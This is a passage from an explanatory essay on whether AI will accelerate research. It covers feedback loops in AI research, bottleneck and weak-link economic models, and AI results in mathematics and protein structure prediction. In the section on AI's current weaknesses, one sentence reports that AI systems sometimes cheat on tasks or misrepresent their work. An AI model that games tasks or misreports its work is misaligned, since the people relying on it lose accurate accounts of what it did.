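AI companies could help settle how much AI research depends on computing power. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. The supply of computing power also won't stay fixed, since better AI earns money that pays for more chips. But that feedback loop depends on factories and power stations, so it is slower than one that depends only on software.

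### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad wrote *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) before most of these estimates existed. In it, he doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He starts by arguing that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then slow down, as the world's population did after a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026.

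Thorstad also argues that ideas will get harder to find whoever is looking for them. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and replacing the anglers doesn't bring those fish back. He is right, but r already accounts for this through β. In the software loop, each discovery also adds researchers, so the outcome depends on whether that effect is stronger than the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

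His third objection is that bottlenecks limit the speed-up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. This is a good argument against unlimited growth, but recent versions of the claim predict a speed-up of about tenfold. The objection would be more damaging if half of AI research couldn't be automated, because the research could then become at most twice as fast.

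Hardware also faces physical limits. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The software loop doesn't need smaller transistors, but software has limits too. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

His most interesting objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

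Ord partly answers Thorstad by pointing out that linear progress on one scale can be exponential on another. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one. This shows only that Thorstad's evidence is inconclusive. A full answer would require measuring how much more research a better model gets done.

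Thorstad is more successful against the older arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supposed that more intelligent designers would build proportionately more intelligent machines, and his main evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer when an average person could not. That is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy improvements were plentiful. Bostrom illustrated his case by supposing that machines had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind chips grew 18-fold. The case for an intelligence explosion needs better evidence, and the estimates of r are an attempt to provide it.

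### What AI contributes to AI research today

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it. At Anthropic, it wrote over 80 per cent of approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted by the staff time they take. Between March and August 2026, the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. The company made these ratings itself and has not published the task list.

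AI can also handle much longer tasks than it used to. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), by a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the time horizons that METR measured: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. METR's November figure of 27 hours continues this trend. The trend is the strongest evidence that AI is getting better at the kind of work AI researchers do, but it doesn't show that AI's own contributions to research are driving the improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models could have sped up progress whether or not AI helped to invent them.

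A more direct test is how much faster researchers work with AI. METR (2026) cites self-reported speed-ups of about two times in its own survey and four times in Anthropic's, but urges great caution about both. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount.

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to check whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimated that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. They assumed that software efficiency grows in step with research effort. The loop then sustains itself only if each added point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

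Anthropic's best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. A fourfold speed-up over that range is only 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is lower. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold speed-up. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger, because recent models help researchers much more than earlier ones did.

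Tests of AI working alone show where it is still weak. On optimisation problems, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and models that score well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive.

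AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two tests of AI agents on research that is harder to score. The agents did all the engineering needed to study two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Chan and colleagues mention a qualified success, an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading AI conference, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

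AI does best where it can check quickly whether an idea works. One system made a piece of code used in protein prediction run more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. But people have made the deeper advances in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. One of those advances, a new training method called Muon, cut the training time by 21 per cent.

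If this pattern continues, the loop may produce spurts of growth instead of a lasting explosion. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that runs at half its maximum possible speed. AI might perfect it within days, but could only double its speed. They also think AI could become superb at improving algorithms without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Such an explosion would do more for mathematics and programming than for medicine.

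The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the score fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow, would suggest a slowdown.

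The curve is limited evidence because it covers only 13 models and a small set of test data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects its shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later, because most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. A company that neglected pretraining for a few years and then returned to it could produce a similar bend. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

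Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused most of it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. But OpenAI also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and that AI-driven research could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

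## Steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Most researchers outside AI have to wait for cells to grow, for a workshop to build a part or for a committee to meet. Suppose a project takes ten years and thinking takes up 40 per cent of that time. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take six years.

In general, if thinking takes up a share s of the time, making it instantaneous speeds the project up by a factor of

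1 ÷ (1 − s).

If thinking became instantaneous, the ten-year project would go about 1.7 times as fast. If thinking became k times faster instead, the project would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k), where s is the share of its time spent thinking. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks relies on it.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instantaneous thinking |
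|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Amodei expects powerful AI to work 10 to 100 times faster than people. The ten-year project would take 6.4 years at the bottom of that range and just over six years at the top, a difference of about four months. The share s includes only thinking that delays the project. For example, a biologist who plans the next experiment while the current one runs won't finish sooner by planning faster.

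But the formula assumes a fixed list of steps, and a better mind could shorten the list. Suppose the six years of waiting consist of six year-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. A researcher who chose experiments well enough to need only three would cut the waiting to three years.

Running experiments at the same time also saves years, as the vaccine makers showed in 2020, but it requires many more experiments when each result determines what to try next. If every experiment has ten possible follow-ups, a laboratory that runs three stages at once needs 111 experiments (1 + 10 + 100) instead of the three it would need in sequence. A mind that could rule out most of the follow-ups by reasoning or simulation would need far fewer than 111. This is one reason to expect, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that progress will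 speed up most where simulation works well.

A field can also speed up without any single project finishing sooner. If a thousand times as many six-year projects start this year, a thousand times as many will finish in six years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that this helps only if the work divides into different useful tasks that people can do at the same time and then combine. Two six-year projects won't fit into a decade if one has to build on the results of the other, however many researchers there are.

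### What research has to wait for

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world. Growing bacteria can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Experiments often build on one another, so Amodei thinks a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence could reduce.

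The second limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists have too little of it, but in biology the problem is more often quality. Amodei used to measure the proteins in biological samples, and the results didn't show which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it was, or what stage of its life the cell had reached. A more intelligent analyst might guess some of this, but would need a better instrument to know it.

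The third is complexity. Amodei's examples are chaotic systems, which nobody can predict far ahead, and human metabolism, where so many chemical reactions affect each other that it is hard to isolate the effect of one or change it predictably.

Human constraints, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, come fourth. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced their effect on the world. Human constraints also slow research. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points out that getting a biomedical grant funded takes 12 to 18 months, and argues that the tasks AI does well, such as searching the literature and analysing data, don't hold up most research programmes.

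The last constraint is physical law. Nothing can travel faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei thinks physical law is the only absolute limit. He expects intelligence to gradually find ways around the others, for example by replacing animal experiments or helping to improve the clinical trial system. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of his essay, goes further and asks how anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided.

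Designed minds might find ways around some slow steps, but many of those ways are slow too. Before scientists can trust a test on cells to replace a test on animals, they have to compare the two, which means running the animal experiments. A bigger particle accelerator takes years to build. Grant decisions are the easiest to speed up, since a funder could make them in a week if it wanted to. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting early on institutional obstacles like these, such as bureaucracy that makes it hard for governments to use advanced AI.

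### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a similar argument about economic output. It models an economy of many tasks, all essential. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A task becomes a weak link when its slowness limits everything else.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, tasks are complements, like the engine and wheels of a car. With two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

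1 ÷ (½ ÷ a + ½ ÷ b),

where a and b are the amounts of each task. This is the earlier formula for computing and thought in AI research, with both exponents set to −1. If a and b start at 1, doubling a raises output by a third, and no increase in a can more than double it. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, output never exceeds 1.35. At 1 or above there is no ceiling.

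This leads to their most surprising result. Suppose that software became infinitely productive at everything it does today and nothing else changed. If s is software's share of the economy and σ is the elasticity, output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5, the outer exponent is 1 and this formula is the same as the one for elapsed time, except that it uses a share of spending instead of a share of time. Software's share is about 2 per cent, so infinite software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti then make the same calculation for all work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they estimate is a third of the economy.

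| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite output of all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | just under 20% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | about 240% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The calculation leaves out the new uses that engineers would immediately find for infinite software, such as driving lorries or running laboratory robots, and any inventions that would follow. It is best read as a warning against assuming that a huge advance in one industry would be equally huge for the whole economy.

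The elasticity is the crucial number, and the best evidence that it is below 1 comes from computers. The share of income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have kept growing as chips improved. Charles Jones explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. That was a good description of computers before AI, but it may not hold for machines that can also choose the matrix.

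### Weak links in research

For the claim about designed minds, weak links in research matter more than weak links in the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) asks how much faster a research team with a fixed budget would progress if its machines improved.

Inputs other than labour account for about a third of research spending in rich countries. If they became infinitely productive and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Eliminating a third of the work would make research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks would add another factor of 1.5. But AI can't replace a microscope or a building. If it could do only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

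AI speeds up progress much more when it takes over the work of human researchers. If machines were infinitely productive at everything they did, progress would be four times as fast if AI took over a quarter of the researchers' tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90 per cent. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however productive it is. If it took over 80 per cent, machines would need to be only ten times as productive as today's to reach the same speed-up.

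These figures assume that laboratory equipment improves without limit too. If AI did all the human work perfectly and for free, but equipment and materials stayed as they are, the same formula would give a ninefold speed-up, or just under fivefold with an elasticity of 0.3. Amodei's tenfold forecast for biology is therefore at the optimistic end of what this model allows, unless AI also makes experiments cheaper or research budgets grow.

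The elasticity of 0.5 comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found about this value for the typical field. However, they measured how the contributions of different people combine, and people and machines might combine differently. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the elasticity between computing and researchers near zero in one of its two models, where experiments have to grow with the largest systems.

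### More code, but few more releases

Software development is the best place to look for weak links today, because AI does much of the work and developers record every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

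The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own and return the finished changes. The table shows how much developers' output rose after they adopted all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
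| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. They calculate that this fits an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. But their calculation assumes that weak links caused the pattern, so it isn't independent evidence for that explanation.

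Other explanations could account for part of the gap. AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same task, and each release may now contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out software that companies write for their own use. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, although the researchers ran similar tests on coding tools without AI as a check on this.

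The gains shrink further once software reaches its users. More new apps are appearing in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. Evidently something besides writing code limits their use, perhaps the quality of the apps or the time people take to find them.

Their model also implies that an AI tool that makes the last stage slightly faster can increase final output more than one that makes the first stage vastly faster, because its gains don't have to pass through all the other stages. Agents that could reliably review code and prepare releases would directly speed up the stages that most limit output.

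### What automation has done so far

Jones and Tonetti used their model to study how much past growth came from machines taking over more tasks. In American private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, while the share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third to about four-fifths.

A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper than a worker, so the switch itself brings almost no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference in their rates of improvement has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

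They then imagined that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on a new task. In that case, 87 per cent of the later growth in TFP would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but those tasks would have shrunk to almost nothing as a share of the economy, so doing them even better would hardly have mattered. If designed minds follow the same pattern, they will add more to growth by learning new kinds of work than by getting better at the work they already do.

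The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. To work out which tasks machines did in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them, a measurement they call "heroic". If tasks moved to machines at half the estimated rate, the machines' advantage almost vanishes, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. Lowering the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the figure to 57 per cent. Raising it to 0.5 gives 134 per cent, which means productivity would have fallen.

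The paper is also a draft from March 2026, with a warning on its first page that the numbers may change. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two economists gave that February, puts automation's contribution to growth at around half.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output pays for research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks.

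In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060 the average person is 13 per cent richer than if growth had never accelerated, a gain that would be hard to notice.

In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they gained on people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer applies.

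Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 raise the figure to 13 per cent, from just under 10 in the March draft. A century of progress in a decade would require total factor productivity alone to grow by about 13 per cent a year for ten years, so even the revised simulation reaches that pace only in the 2040s.

Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends on a number that works like r in the software loop. If some tasks always remain for people but their share shrinks towards zero, it is roughly

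(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%.

Whether growth explodes depends on a calculation that multiplies the automation rate by 1.43, adds 0.5 per cent and divides the sum by 3 per cent. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 1.43 follows from the elasticity of 0.3, the 0.5 per cent is an assumption about how fast people improve at their work, and the 3 per cent is the economy's initial growth rate, including population growth. The result is just below 1 at an automation rate of 1.7 per cent, the rate in private business, and about 2 at 4 per cent, the rate in computers.

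If ChatGPT had estimated slightly faster automation, the first simulation would also have ended in an explosion, though a very slow one. Over the next few decades, the threshold therefore matters less than how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

### Whether the weak links will last

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says that little in this model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He thinks the model is a reasonable way to measure past automation but is unlikely to persuade people who expect AI to be different.

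One of his objections is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would concentrate their research on whatever was holding them up, because solving that would be the most profitable. This is a good point, but a strong incentive doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. In 2005, driverless vehicles competed in a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. More than twenty years later, people still do most of the driving, even though companies have had a strong incentive to automate it.

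Coey also objects that the model treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. He adds that Jones and Tonetti set its parameters from decades of data, so the last few years have little effect on them. He suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers would grow with investment in AI and who could relieve the shortage of human labour. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than modelling them.

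Another weakness of the simulations, which matters more for technology than for the economy, is that research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and teaching in a kindergarten. Slow automation of these jobs would hold back total output, but it is hard to see why it would hold back mathematics or the design of new materials. Research could therefore speed up well before the economy does. The weak links would matter again when someone tried to build and sell the results.

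General-purpose robots would have an even larger effect. Past machines mostly took over one task at a time, which is why the automation rate has been so steady. A robot that could learn most physical jobs as well as a person can would take over a large share of the remaining tasks within a few years. Energy, materials and factory space would then replace human labour as the main constraint. Data that begin in 1950 cannot show when such a robot will arrive.

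*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that meets some of these objections. It has several research sectors, progress in one helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and just 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The result holds even with bottlenecks, provided AI takes over tasks fast enough.

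The two models disagree mainly about that condition. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once machines do everything, but even their fast simulation takes until almost 2060. Demirer and colleagues' data offer one way to test which model is closer to the truth. If AI is removing weak links quickly, releases should start to catch up with commits, but they had not done so by early 2026. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, a little over a quarter as much. With all three generations of tools, releases gained only a sixth as much as commits.

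## What AI has sped up in science so far

If slow physical steps hold research back, AI should so far have made the most difference where people can check ideas without experiments, as MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Mathematics should have sped up most, because a proof needs no laboratory, followed by fields that can compute answers from existing measurements, and then by fields that grow cells or mix chemicals. By December 2026 this had roughly happened, although the evidence is thinner for fields further from mathematics.

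### Mathematics

As recently as May 2026, AI solved open problems in mathematics only occasionally. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding ten new results at about $2,000. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described the results up to then as either counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove or applications of known techniques that experts on the problem didn't know of or hadn't thought to use.

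In September an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. OpenAI also gave the model about 4,000 other open problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 of them, a success rate of about 9 per cent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. That average covers only the successes. If each failure used as much, the total was equivalent to about 12,000 hours, or 32 for each problem at least partly solved, which is still very little for questions that experts had failed to solve for decades.

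Many of these solutions came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At first, 127 of the 372 problems had Lean code. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Well over a hundred results would therefore hold even if every unchecked one were wrong. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. None of the three had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

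The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, had been open since 1859. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and the company's AI model Claude had worked out in about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Alpöge suggested a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. People contributed more to this proof than to most of the October results, which OpenAI says came from a single prompt to a single agent.

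Translating proofs into Lean has probably sped up even more than finding them. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a rule of thumb that a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours to translate by hand. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken

166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours.

OpenAI did it in 17 hours, which is nearly 8,000 times faster. But the factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many copies of the model may have worked in parallel. In a second case, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job for which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

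### How this compares with the human rate

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a rough baseline for how quickly people solve hard problems. It records when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and when, if ever, they were settled. The data fit a half-life of 117 years, so people settle about 0.6 per cent of the open conjectures each year. At that rate, they would settle about 24 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems in a year.

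The table applies this rate to the October results, counted three ways. The last count uses a list of the 500 most important open problems, 90 of which the release addressed, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| What counts as a success | Number | Expected from people in a year | Years of human progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 372 problems | 372 of 4,000 | 24 | 16 |
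| Problems with Lean code at release | 127 of 4,000 | 24 | 5 |
| Problems on the top-500 list | 90 of 500 | 3 | 30 |

All of this took a few weeks. There are good reasons not to take the numbers literally, but if we did, mathematics would have gone at least fifty times faster than normal.

The most important caveat is that conjectures with Wikipedia articles are unusually hard. Ordinary research problems are solved much sooner, and many of OpenAI's 4,000 may have been ordinary. If their half-life were 20 years, people would settle about 136 of them a year, and the 372 October results would amount to less than three years of human progress. Several mathematicians also found some of the questions so specific that they suspect the model posed them itself, and a problem that nobody has worked on isn't open in the same sense as the Riemann hypothesis. The 372 results include partial solutions,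 and OpenAI hasn't said which problems its model failed to solve.

The top-500 list avoids some of these difficulties but has others. According to ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models ranked the problems by comparing them in pairs, and the ranking does not represent a consensus of experts. Buzzard looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant.

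A fairer test is to count only problems that mathematicians had listed in advance, as METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) does. By August, AI had helped to solve three that year, including one half of a two-part problem. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is now much stronger. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven "Millennium" problems, and people solved one in the next 26 years. AI then solved or helped to solve two, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, within eleven weeks.

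Even with the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to say how much time AI saved. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier and that they were still checking it. AI brought the result forward by perhaps a year if Masullo's proof holds up, but might have saved decades if it doesn't.

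The October rate may not last, either. It came from applying a new kind of mathematical ability to a backlog of problems that had built up over generations. The first pass solves the problems within the model's reach, so a second pass by the same model would solve fewer. On the other hand, the model tried most problems only once, and the next models will be better.

### Proofs and understanding

Mathematicians value hard problems largely because people have to invent new ideas to solve them and can then use those ideas elsewhere. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields Medal winners published a letter warning that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed it.

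The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it, and the Fields medallist James Maynard points out that nobody else does either (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, worries that the literature could grow enormously within a decade or two without any community of people who really understand it (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat translation, though Fermat's theorem was old and already had a known proof.

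Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but people still have to work out what it proves. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

The dispute over another Millennium problem is more serious. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. The physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the released code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement explicitly rules out as a solution. If he is right, the theorem is true but does not solve the Millennium problem.

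Mathematicians' understanding could catch up with AI proofs, however. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating recognised many ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that people had toyed with but never put together, so mathematicians can learn from proofs like it.

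How much of this becomes technology is yet another question. One October result concerns the multiplication of large grids of numbers, which takes up much of the world's computing. The number of steps needed for a grid with n rows grows as n raised to some power, and the model lowered the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. For a million rows, this would in theory cut the steps about fivefold:

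1,000,000^(2.37 − 2.25) ≈ 5.

Mathematicians regard the result as a great advance, but the new method has so much overhead in practice that nobody has yet found a case where it runs faster.

### Protein structures

Biology had a breakthrough six years earlier. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, usually in minutes or hours.

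In 2020 AlphaFold entered a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method had an error of nearly three ångströms. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many structures as experimenters had measured in half a century.

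Those measurements also made AlphaFold possible, because it learned from well over a hundred thousand of them in a public archive. An AI in 1980, however capable, could not have done the same. AlphaFold sped up a field that had already spent decades collecting and sharing its results, and few other parts of biology have a comparable archive.

AlphaFold's predictions also leave much for experiments to determine. AlphaFold gives a shape, but proteins move, and many have parts with no fixed shape. The 2020 version also ignores the other molecules that a protein binds to, which are often what drug designers most need to know about. A 2024 version predicts many of these combinations, but less reliably. In *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses and Accelerate but Do Not Replace Experimental Structure Determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared predictions directly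 with laboratory data. Many matched very closely, but some with high confidence scores were wrong in the details or in how the parts of the protein fitted together.

The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, found in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. The comparison wasn't randomised, and biologists who take up a new tool early may have been more productive anyway. Even if AlphaFold caused the whole increase, a thousandfold rise in the number of available structures increased the next step in the research by less than 50 per cent. When developers used AI to write code, the gains also shrank between writing the code and finishing the software.

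### Laboratory experiments

When AI directs experiments, it usually works in a loop. A model proposes experiments, robots carry them out, and the model uses the results to propose the next round.

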